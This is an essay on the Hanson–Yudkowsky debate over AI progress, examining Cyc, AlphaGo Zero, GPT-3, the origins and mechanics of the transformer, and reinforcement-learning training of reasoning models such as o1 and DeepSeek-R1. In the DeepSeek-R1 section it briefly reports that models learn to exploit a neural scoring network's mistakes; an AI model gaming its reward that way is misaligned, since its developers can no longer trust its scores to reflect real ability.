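Cyc was a deliberate bet on content. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha wrote that content was the bottleneck in achieving AI, and that researchers could make only limited progress by adjusting architecture, implementation and representation. They changed Cyc's design only when a new piece of knowledge wouldn't fit into it.

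Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and rules, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, according to Liu. That comes to about 60 entries per person per working day, at nearly $7 each. Lenat kept predicting a takeoff in learning, but it never came. In 2016 the company Lucid was trying to sell the technology. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Lucid's work with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request in plain English and get back suitable patients, with the reasoning behind each choice.

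Liu found that Cyc's known commercial uses all relied on standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM also sell, and saw no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage. Cyc also never took part in public benchmarks. Guha, who later worked at Google, has a more favorable view of the project. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, he credits it with many new ideas, including ways to represent context and to reason at scale. Shortly before he died in 2023, Lenat argued for combining a system like Cyc with large language models.

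In December 2008, when Cyc was 24 years old, Hanson praised it in a post. He called its knowledge base "truly spectacular" in size, scope and integration, and expected any serious AI project to import it. He did not expect human-level AI from it soon, because it still held only a small fraction of what people know.

Yudkowsky was appalled by Cyc, and said in an exchange he and Hanson later reprinted that it consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random label and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play just as well. He thought Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but that the rest only looked like knowledge because human readers already knew what words such as "engineer" meant. He added that Cyc had no probabilistic reasoning, no decision theory, and no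 way to sense or act.

Hanson answered that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. A commenter on his post gave a better reply, borrowed from cryptography. A short coded message can be decoded in many ways, but a long enough one has only one sensible reading. Similarly, "G1757 is on the G1759" could be about a cat on a mat or a dog on a sofa. Other statements describing the shape of G1757's pupils would rule out the dog, and with enough statements only one interpretation might fit.

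Language models have since given this reply some support. A model receives each token as an arbitrary number and learns to use it only from how it appears alongside other tokens. Meaningless labels can therefore carry useful knowledge, as long as there are enough of them and the system can learn from their patterns. Cyc's inference engine could only derive consequences from what the staff had entered. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc lacked something essential, but the arbitrary labels weren't the main problem.

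In the discussion under the post, Hanson also predicted that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible "well before" AIs able to use ordinary human writing, because Cyc is more structured and easier to parse. One reader agreed, asking whether anyone really imagined an AI that would skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Another pointed out that Google already had the web and many scanned books, and had shown little interest in Cyc. AI developers later used the web and books without starting from curated databases.

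By 2011 Hanson had retreated somewhat. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat had sought the wrong content or format. These explanations preserve his view that content matters, but they make it harder to test, since anyone can explain a failed system by supposing that it needed to know more. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of how the two men's predictions turned out, scores Cyc as a clear win for Yudkowsky.

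### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had trained on games by strong players before it beat the world's leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and a neural network with random parameters.

The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to look ahead along the most promising lines, and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the moves the search selected, and its estimates better match the actual results. The improved network strengthens the search, which produces better examples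 for the next round of training. After three days the program was better than any human.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, including standard opening sequences and methods of teaching children, and DeepMind had discarded all of it and produced a stronger player. As he understood Hanson, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. He also stressed that the design had become simpler, and that Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to far surpassing humans in about two years, without any AI improving its own design. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo.

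He had made a similar claim about earlier progress in Go, and Hanson had answered in *How Different AGI Software* that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference to one product, but that such cases are rare. To the new claim, Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple general tools that far outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot for a simple tool. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and in those systems, he argued, the mass of detail matters more. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more tool, which his view had always allowed for.

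Hanson's reply is consistent with what he said in 2008, but it means that almost no single system can count as evidence against his view until someone builds a very broad one. He said that neither view could easily be proved wrong. He also mentioned his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, and progress since then has been much faster than that.

Go is also unusually well suited to learning through self-play. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, the rules settle who won, and practice requires only computing time. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in its first three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. A medical researcher has no such simulator for human bodies. Yudkowsky suggested that Hanson's supporters might now object that the real world holds many facts that even a very fast mind would find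 hard to learn. He asked them to write that assumption down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

The trained AlphaGo Zero contains a great deal of content, in the form of skill at judging positions, but it produced that content itself from computing power and the rules of the game. It is therefore good evidence that a machine doesn't always need to inherit what people know, and weaker evidence that a machine can be powerful without knowing much. The program also didn't depend on one new idea. Yudkowsky himself wrote that if others couldn't reproduce it, this was because Google had special chips or because DeepMind was skilled at using existing ideas such as ResNets, a published design for very deep networks.

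Evidence from other games is mixed. The 2023 review states that DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II and OpenAI's for Dota 2 both needed human data, and counts this slightly in Hanson's favour. Both video games involve hidden information and are closer to real life than Go. The claim is true of DeepMind's AlphaStar, which began by imitating recorded human games, but not of OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, which started from random parameters and learned by playing against itself. OpenAI's engineers did help it in other ways, by rewarding intermediate achievements such as collecting gold and by writing scripts for buying items. These are also human content, but far less of it than a library of expert games.

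### GPT and the meaning of content

One commenter on Hanson's 2017 reply, who leaned towards Hanson, said they would move towards Yudkowsky's view if long-run data showed AI systems gaining ability without gaining complexity. OpenAI's GPT models soon came close to fitting that description. GPT-3, released in 2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 from the year before, but more than a hundred times as many parameters. It is a transformer, a general-purpose network for sequences, and OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in a large collection of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. Nobody programmed in grammar or a list of capital cities, but it could translate, answer questions about history and write simple programs.

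Hanson's supporters can point to GPT-3's training text. A network of the same design with random parameters produces gibberish, so nearly everything useful that GPT-3 can do depends on what people wrote. It trained on about 300 billion tokens. At a rough guess of ten tokens per entry, Cyc's 30 million entries held about a thousandth as much. On these figures, Lenat could have been right that a machine needs an enormous stock of human knowledge but have badly misjudged how much it needs and how to collect it.

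The 2023 review also leans toward this view. It notes that developers take great care over the mixture of text, such as how much of it should be computer code, and that Google's PaLM 2 paper lists 18 authors for the data section, more than for the architecture section. It also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundred little things rather than a few big ones.

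Whether learned text is content in Hanson's sense depends on which of his statements one uses. Learned text clearly qualifies if content is whatever a mind has taken in. But Hanson also described content as modular, and a neural network's knowledge is not very modular. An engineer could copy Cyc's statements about Paris into another database, whereas GPT-3's knowledge of Paris is spread over parameters that also serve other purposes.

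But learned content has turned out to be quite portable. Yudkowsky had expected that two AIs which each formed their own concept of an apple would end up with thoughts "effectively written in a different language", even if they shared a design. Hanson expected designs to converge and sharing to become easy. The review concludes that Hanson was right on this point, because most developers settled on transformers and now routinely reuse one network's internal representations in another system. They can even average the parameters of two networks that share a design and training data, and get a sensible blend. It seems reasonable, then, to count what a model learns from text as content, though it is less tidy than the content Hanson had in mind in 2008.

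GPT-3 only partly supports Hanson's view. He had dismissed something much like pretraining as fantasy, and he expected machines to use hand-organised knowledge first. Instead, GPT-3 was a general learner that learned directly from text, without anyone translating it into logic. But Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person does, and GPT-3 was trained on over a thousand times as many words as a child hears while growing up.

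Yudkowsky later made a stronger claim, telling the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson thought AIs would need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky recalled countering that people design cars even though their brains have no "Car Design Cortex". The reviewer searched the collected debate for this argument and couldn't find it, but the book leaves out many of the original comments, so Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere.

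The book does contain a related prediction. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a machine to replace a human in a job such as biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs. That is a claim about breadth. Neither it nor his belief that only a few insights were missing implies that the machine's design would be simple. As the reviewer points out, a few insights are enough to explain how to steer a rocket, but rockets are still complicated.

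In a later comment, Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than he had argued in their debate. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more compute. In a published conversation with Ngo in late 2021, he said he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his most powerful argument against Hanson, and had missed that AI could advance quickly in "a more boring way", by "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something" (TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks).

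He thinks this shows that Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress were wrong, and he has a good case about speed. But it supports Hanson more than Yudkowsky on what causes progress, because Hanson had given computing power far more of the credit.

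## Where the transformer came from and what was new in it

GPT-3 and nearly all the large language models that followed it are transformers. Eight researchers working at Google published the design in 2017, and it has as good a claim as any other recent idea in AI to be the kind of architectural insight Yudkowsky had in mind. But they replaced one part of an existing kind of system and kept many others, so judging that claim requires looking at the earlier systems.

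### Reading one word at a time

Before 2017 the leading networks for text were recurrent, which means that they read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM has a memory, which is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and updates it at every word. In the usual version, each update follows the rule

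cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

where *c* is the memory and *g* is new information computed from the current word and the network's previous output. The two "gates", *f* and *i*, are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new information to add. A third gate sets how much of the memory the network passes on to the next step and to the layer above.

A long text has to fit into the same thousand numbers of memory as a short one. Old information also fades. If the *f* gate for one number in the memory averages 0.95, only about 8% of what that number held is left after 50 words. The network can learn to keep a gate close to 1, but then the old information takes up room that newer words might need.

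Recurrence also makes training slow. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a computer can look up the vectors (lists of numbers) for all the words in a text at once, but it can't compute the network's state at the hundredth word until it has the state at the ninety-ninth. It also has to go through the text step by step, in reverse, to work out the corrections to the parameters. Training time therefore grows with the length of the text, and adding processors doesn't help much.

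This was a serious problem because researchers train neural networks on graphics chips (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at the same time. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight researchers, said in an interview, The Batch's *AI Transformed*, that a chip multiplying a single vector by a matrix of parameters spends 99% of the time fetching the matrix from memory. To avoid this waste, the chip has to process many examples together, but their intermediate results fill its memory, which limits the size of the model and the length of the texts.

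### Attention as an aid to translation

Researchers dealt with the forgetting first. Early neural translation systems used one recurrent network to read a sentence and compress it into a single vector, and another to write the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected the single vector was a bottleneck. They kept a separate vector for every word of the original sentence and added a mechanism they called attention. Before writing each word of the translation, their system scored all these vectors for relevance, turned the scores into weights that added up to one, and took the weighted average. A small neural network, trained along with the rest of the system, did the scoring.

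The researchers trained systems with and without attention on the same English and French texts, for about five days each, and compared them using BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches one by a human. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. The system without attention got much worse as sentences became longer, but the other showed no such decline, even at 50 words or more. One test sentence defined a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, "based on his status as a health care worker". The system without attention translated the beginning well but turned the quoted phrase into French for "depending on his state of health".

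Even with attention, neural networks did not yet translate as well as the best conventional systems. After longer training the system scored 28.45, against 33.30 for Moses, a conventional program that pieced translations together from a table of phrases. It scored slightly higher than Moses only on sentences without unfamiliar words. Training was also as slow as before, because recurrent networks still read the source sentence and wrote the translation.

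### Self-attention with three words

Bahdanau and colleagues used attention to connect a translation to its original. Self-attention connects the words of a single text to each other. The network multiplies the vector for each word by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly speaking, the query represents what information would be useful at that position, the key represents what kind of information the position offers, and the value is the information itself. The network compares each query with every key, and the better they match, the more of the corresponding value it uses.

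Suppose the query for "herself" in the sentence "Mary hurt herself" is (2, 1, 0, 0). The network computes the query's dot product with each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It then divides each dot product by √d, which here is √4 = 2, because *d* is how many numbers the query has. Finally, a step called softmax raises *e* to the power of each result and divides each power by their total (e² + e¹ + e⁰ ≈ 11.1), so that the weights are positive and add up to one.

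| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| herself | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The new vector for "herself" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). Most of it comes from "Mary", the word "herself" refers to. Training produces this connection by adjusting the three matrices until useful pairs of words match, so nobody programs it in.

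The network does this for every word. If the rows of the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the words, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. No row depends on the result for another row, so a chip can compute them all at once. A word can also draw on another word a thousand places away in one step, whereas in an LSTM the information would have to survive a thousand updates.

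*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, gives a reason for dividing the dot product of a query and a key by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. If the entries vary independently with a variance of 1, the dot product has a variance of *d*. With vectors of 64 numbers, a typical dot product is therefore around 8 in size. A gap of 8 between two scores would give one word about 3,000 times the weight of the other. When softmax is that one-sided, small changes to the parameters barely affect the output and training stalls. Dividing by 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to 2.7.

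A network learning to predict the next word must not have access to that word. The transformer therefore sets the scores for all later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. This lets it train on predicting every word of a text in one pass.

### Heads, positions and the rest of the layer

A single weighted average blurs together different kinds of information. The 2017 design therefore runs eight smaller attention calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer. Each head has its own matrices and works with vectors of 64 numbers, and the network joins the eight results into one vector of 512 numbers. The eight heads together take about as much computation as one full-sized head. Vaswani and colleagues found that some heads had learned to link "its" to the noun it stood for, and others to link "making" to "more difficult" several words later.

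Self-attention takes no account of word order, so without some extra signal, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look alike. The transformer marks each word's position by adding a second vector to the word's own. The numbers in this second vector come from sine and cosine waves of different lengths, a bit like clock hands turning at different speeds.

After attention, a small two-layer network processes each position's vector separately, expanding it from 512 numbers to 2,048 and then shrinking it back to 512. In the half of the system that reads the original sentence, these networks hold twice as many parameters as the attention, so the paper's title, "Attention Is All You Need", overstates the role of attention.

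Two other techniques make it possible to stack many layers. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a change to the vector, and information and corrections can pass directly through the stack. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard average and spread, which stops them from growing or shrinking out of control.

Vaswani and colleagues credited residual connections to Kaiming He and colleagues, who had used them for recognising images, and layer normalisation to Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton, who had published it in 2016. Self-attention also predated the transformer. In 2016, Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata used a form of it inside an LSTM. The same year, Ankur Parikh and colleagues used attention without any recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit,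 one of those colleagues, went on to work on the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues also borrowed the method for adjusting the parameters, the splitting of rare words into pieces and the division of the system into a reading half and a writing half.

The main change in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) was the removal of recurrence. The transformer was, to its authors' knowledge, the first system to turn one sequence into another using only self-attention to represent them. The paper also introduced multiple attention heads and the division of attention scores by √d.

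### Scores, costs and component tests

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French. They trained a base version with 65 million parameters for 12 hours on eight GPUs, and a big one with 213 million for three and a half days. The table compares both with the best earlier single network and the best earlier ensemble, a group of networks that translate together.

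| System | German BLEU | German training, FLOP | French BLEU | French training, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single network | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The clearest result is in German, where the base transformer beat every earlier system with about a sixth of the compute used by the best single network. In French, the base version scored below all the earlier systems in the comparison, while the big version came first, half a point ahead of an ensemble that had used fifty times as much compute. That lead is slightly uncertain because the paper gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in two places and 41.0 in a third, and the lower figure would put it behind the best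 ensembles.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the FLOP figures by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip, rather than counting the arithmetic each system did. If an LSTM leaves a chip idle, that idle time adds to its figure, so the transformer's savings come both from needing less arithmetic and from keeping the chips busier. This is the right measure for someone paying for the chips, but it doesn't show how much of the transformer's advantage comes from a better way of processing language.

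They also changed the base model one feature at a time and measured the effect on a separate set of German translations, where the unchanged model scored 25.8. With one head instead of eight it scored 24.9, and with 32 heads 25.4. Using learned position signals in place of the waves made almost no difference. Cutting the stack from six layers to two lowered the score to 23.7. Dropout is an older technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising its examples. Turning it off lowered the score by 1.2 points, more than using only one head did. None of these tests removed the residual connections or the normalisation, or put recurrence back, so they don't show how much the central idea contributed.

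Another experiment tested whether the transformer would work on other kinds of tasks. The team trained a four-layer transformer to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences, with very little adjustment for the task. It scored 91.3 after training on only 40,000 sentences. Of the earlier systems they listed that had learned from the same sentences alone, only one scored higher, with 91.7.

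### How the team found it

A footnote in the paper records who did what. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Shazeer proposed the multiple attention heads, the scaling used in attention and the position signals. Niki Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants". Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent long days on new software that, according to the footnote, greatly improved results and massively accelerated the research.

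Shazeer told The Batch that he joined the project after overhearing colleagues in the hallway talk about replacing LSTMs with attention. He liked the idea because LSTMs had frustrated him, especially their computational problems. When the AI chipmaker NVIDIA brought seven of the eight coauthors together on stage in 2024, Llion Jones recalled that the team had begun removing parts of the model, expecting its performance to suffer, and was surprised when it improved. That result led to the paper's title, "Attention Is All You Need."

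These accounts partly support both sides of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. One person, Uszkoreit, proposed a single idea that fits into a sentence. It then took eight people, many discarded variants and a rewritten code base to turn it into a system that beat the existing ones. It would be most useful to know how well Uszkoreit's idea worked before the others improved it, but the accounts don't include this.

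### A deep insight or a recombination

The case for calling the transformer a deep insight is that it applies so widely. Its central formula is one line long and contains nothing specific to translation or even to language. It can be used on any data that can be cut into pieces and turned into vectors. Image models cut a picture into small squares and treat each as a word, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper does much the same with short stretches of sound, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used attention between the amino acids in a protein to predict its shape. AlphaFold 2 also needed many components designed specifically for proteins, but few ideas in AI have been useful in so many fields. Self-attention seems to meet Yudkowsky's definition of an insight.

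It isn't clear how much of this the team foresaw. Gomez said at the NVIDIA event that handling every type of data had been the goal from "day zero", and the paper mentions plans for images, audio and video. In *Transformer*, the announcement on Google's blog, Uszkoreit (2017) was more modest, presenting the design as particularly well suited to understanding language. Shazeer told The Batch he was pleasantly surprised by how well a transformer trained once, at great expense, could be adapted cheaply to all sorts of problems.

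The other reading is that the team recombined existing parts at a good moment. The transformer's ancestry fits the view that Hanson attributed to older AI researchers, that new architectures mostly rearrange old ones. Several of its parts were less than two years old in June 2017. Asked where he gets new ideas, Shazeer answered "Mostly building on old ideas." Two earlier translation systems from other groups, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had also replaced recurrence with convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours, so that chips could process all positions in parallel. Connecting distant words in those systems takes several layers, and more as the distance grows. But the two systems suggest that somebody would have found a parallel replacement for the LSTM fairly soon.

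Shazeer also stressed computational efficiency. He said he had wasted much of his first few years in deep learning on ideas that were too inefficient ever to work, and he attributed much of deep learning's success to its running many orders of magnitude faster than other techniques. At the NVIDIA event he compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. People could have carried out the industrial revolution with steam, he said, but it would have been a pain. On this view, the transformer let people get results that were already possible in principle, but much more efficiently on the chips they had.

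Whether self-attention takes less arithmetic than recurrence depends roughly on the length of the text. For a text of *n* words and vectors of length *d*, the comparing and averaging in a self-attention layer take about n² × d operations, and a recurrent layer takes about n × d². With vectors of 512 numbers, attention needs about a seventeenth as much arithmetic as recurrence at 30 words, the same amount at 512 words, and nearly 200 times as much at 100,000 words. The transformer therefore does more work than a recurrent network on long texts, and it is practical only because chips can do the work in parallel.

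However, suitability for hardware can't be the whole explanation. Bahdanau and colleagues gained nine BLEU points by adding attention to a system that was still recurrent and got no faster. Direct access to distant words is valuable in itself. The 2017 team extended it to every pair of words in a text and removed the recurrence, which had left chips idle. Researchers have since found that the transformer's lead over LSTMs widens with scale.

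The hardware explanation doesn't clearly favour Hanson either. He credited most of AI's successes to old methods on cheaper hardware, but LSTMs, the old method here, could run on the same chips. Using those chips well took a change of architecture. The transformer seems to have been a modest step in ideas with an unusually large effect, partly because computing power was about to become far more plentiful.

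### What models of 2025 and 2026 keep

The 2017 design used one stack of layers to read the text being translated and another to write the translation. The GPT models kept only the second from the start, since a model that just continues a text needs only that one. Changes since then have been smaller. Sebastian Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* how similar DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) still look to GPT-2 (2019). Developers now usually mark positions by rotating the queries and keys, let several heads share keys and values to save memory, and use a slightly different function in the small networks. They have also moved normalisation from after each part of a layer to before it, which makes deep stacks more stable, according to Oakland University's lecture slides *Modern Transformer Upgrades*.

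A larger change was to the small networks that follow attention. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative versions of this network, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 384 experts in each such layer. Each token uses eight of them, so only about 13 billion of the model's 314 billion parameters are active at a time. Hardware still influences such choices. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, says the developers chose 256 experts partly because a power of two that is also a multiple of 128 divides neatly among chips.

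Attention itself has begun to change more quickly. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the designs of 58 publicly documented releases. The number that mixed different kinds of attention or memory rose from none of the six releases in 2022 and 2023 to nine of the 25 in 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 in 2026. The paper also examines eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of September 2026. In five of them, about three-quarters of the layers that connect positions are recurrent, and compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size much as an LSTM does. Unlike an LSTM's updates, theirs have a simple enough mathematical form for a chip to compute many steps together during training.

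Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one of the five. Raschka counts 69 layers of this recurrent type among its 93 in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, and the other 24 use attention over the whole text. The model has no position signals. Its residual connections also use attention, so a layer can draw selectively on the results of earlier layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that, in Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change needed 20% less training compute to match an ordinary one. In the later K3.1 Pro, the 24 attention layers select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query.

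Two features of the 2017 transformer have lasted better than any particular component. All eleven models keep some layers that can look up individual earlier tokens directly, and all of them avoid the slow step-by-step training that made LSTMs impractical at scale. But developers are bringing back some recurrence, so if the essential idea of 2017 was to do without it, they are partly giving that idea up.

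This evidence comes from models whose developers publish their designs, which the leading closed laboratories do not do. In 2023 OpenAI described GPT-4 as a transformer but declined to give further details of its architecture. The strongest models of 2026 may therefore be further from the 2017 design than the open models are, or closer to it.

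## Training models to reason: insight, data or compute?

The largest change in method since the transformer was in how developers train the network, while the network itself stayed almost the same. After pretraining, they give a language model problems whose answers a program can check, let it write long attempts, and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces what developers call reasoning models. OpenAI announced the first of them, o1, in September 2024. Yudkowsky's idea of architecture included how a system learns, so a new way of training could count as a deep insight in his sense.

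### Eight attempts at one problem

Each round of training starts with a problem, such as a contest question with a numerical answer. The model writes several attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A checker scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it, giving 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For programming problems, the checker runs the code on test cases instead.

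The group-relative method, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

weight = (reward − mean reward) / spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the spread is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) ≈ 0.43.

| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Weight |
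|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these weights. If only one attempt had succeeded, its weight would have been 2.65, so a rare success gets more weight than a common one. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

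A cap limits how far one update can change the model, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. The previous standard method needed a second network, about as large as the model, to predict rewards. This method uses the group's average reward instead, which avoids the extra memory.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) announced o1 and reported results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74%. Its score rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method.

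The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more in January 2025, in a paper that later appeared in *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. To make the first, R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first showing it worked solutions. The only rewards were for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

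During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's solutions grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often as it reviewed its steps. But its solutions were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the team added a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training, which made the model a better general assistant but raised the AIME score only to 79.8%.

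R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek estimated cost $202,000. DeepSeek had earlier reported about 2.7 million hours on the same type of chip for pretraining the base model, so reinforcement learning added less than 4% to the pretraining hours. Neither figure includes failed experiments.

### The size of the gain

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by the research group Epoch AI in August 2025, expresses the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve matched o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the gain was about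 ninefold. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with about 10 in the middle.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let the researchers divide up the gain. They assumed that it was an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning training added. They attributed about half the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking, which would be roughly a factor of three each if the total is ten. Extended thinking also made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, which adds to the cost of every question.

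However, extra thinking helps much less without the training. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at each AIME problem and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The attempts were independent, so none could correct a mistake in another.

The gain also extends well beyond mathematics. Epoch AI found improvement on all but about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, where there was essentially none, although reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks have clear right answers, so they probably overstate how much the method helps in general. Epoch AI thinks the gain on these tests is plausibly larger than the transformer's, but that comparison depends heavily on the scale at which the transformer's gain is measured. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought,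 a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this kind of training probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

### Old parts

Almost every part of the method is older than o1. In 1992 Ronald Williams published the basic rule, which makes each action more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. The group-relative method is a version of this rule, known as policy-gradient learning, that uses the group's average reward as the baseline. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve more problems when a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps, which they called chain-of-thought prompting. The same year Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning, trains on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. This is nearly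 the same loop as R1-Zero's, except that STaR learns only from successes.

DeepSeek already had the group-relative method eleven months before R1. Shao and colleagues used it on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model that then beat open models up to ten times its size, so the algorithm can't be what was missing. Later changes to it have been modest. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the original and two well-known successors as different ways of handling the spread of rewards within a group.

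Guo and colleagues' changes were mostly omissions. They didn't start R1-Zero on human solutions, because they suspected these would limit what it could discover. They also avoided using a neural network to score its reasoning, since models learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes. They tried rewarding individual steps and using a tree search like AlphaGo's, but neither worked well enough. Text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and the search tended to get stuck.

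The insight here, if there was one, was that the simple version would work at scale. That was useful to learn, but it is more a discovery about when an old idea works than a new idea. *o1 a technical primer*, written before DeepSeek's paper, describes o1 similarly, as the simplest possible method of adding search to a language model. It connects this to the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which use more compute eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

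### Waiting for better base models

The worked example suggests why the idea might not have worked earlier. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success less than 2% of the time, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. At a success rate of 15%, close to R1-Zero's starting score on the AIME, 93% of groups contain at least one success. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds a corresponding pattern over time, in which progress is flat while rewards are rare and then becomes rapid.

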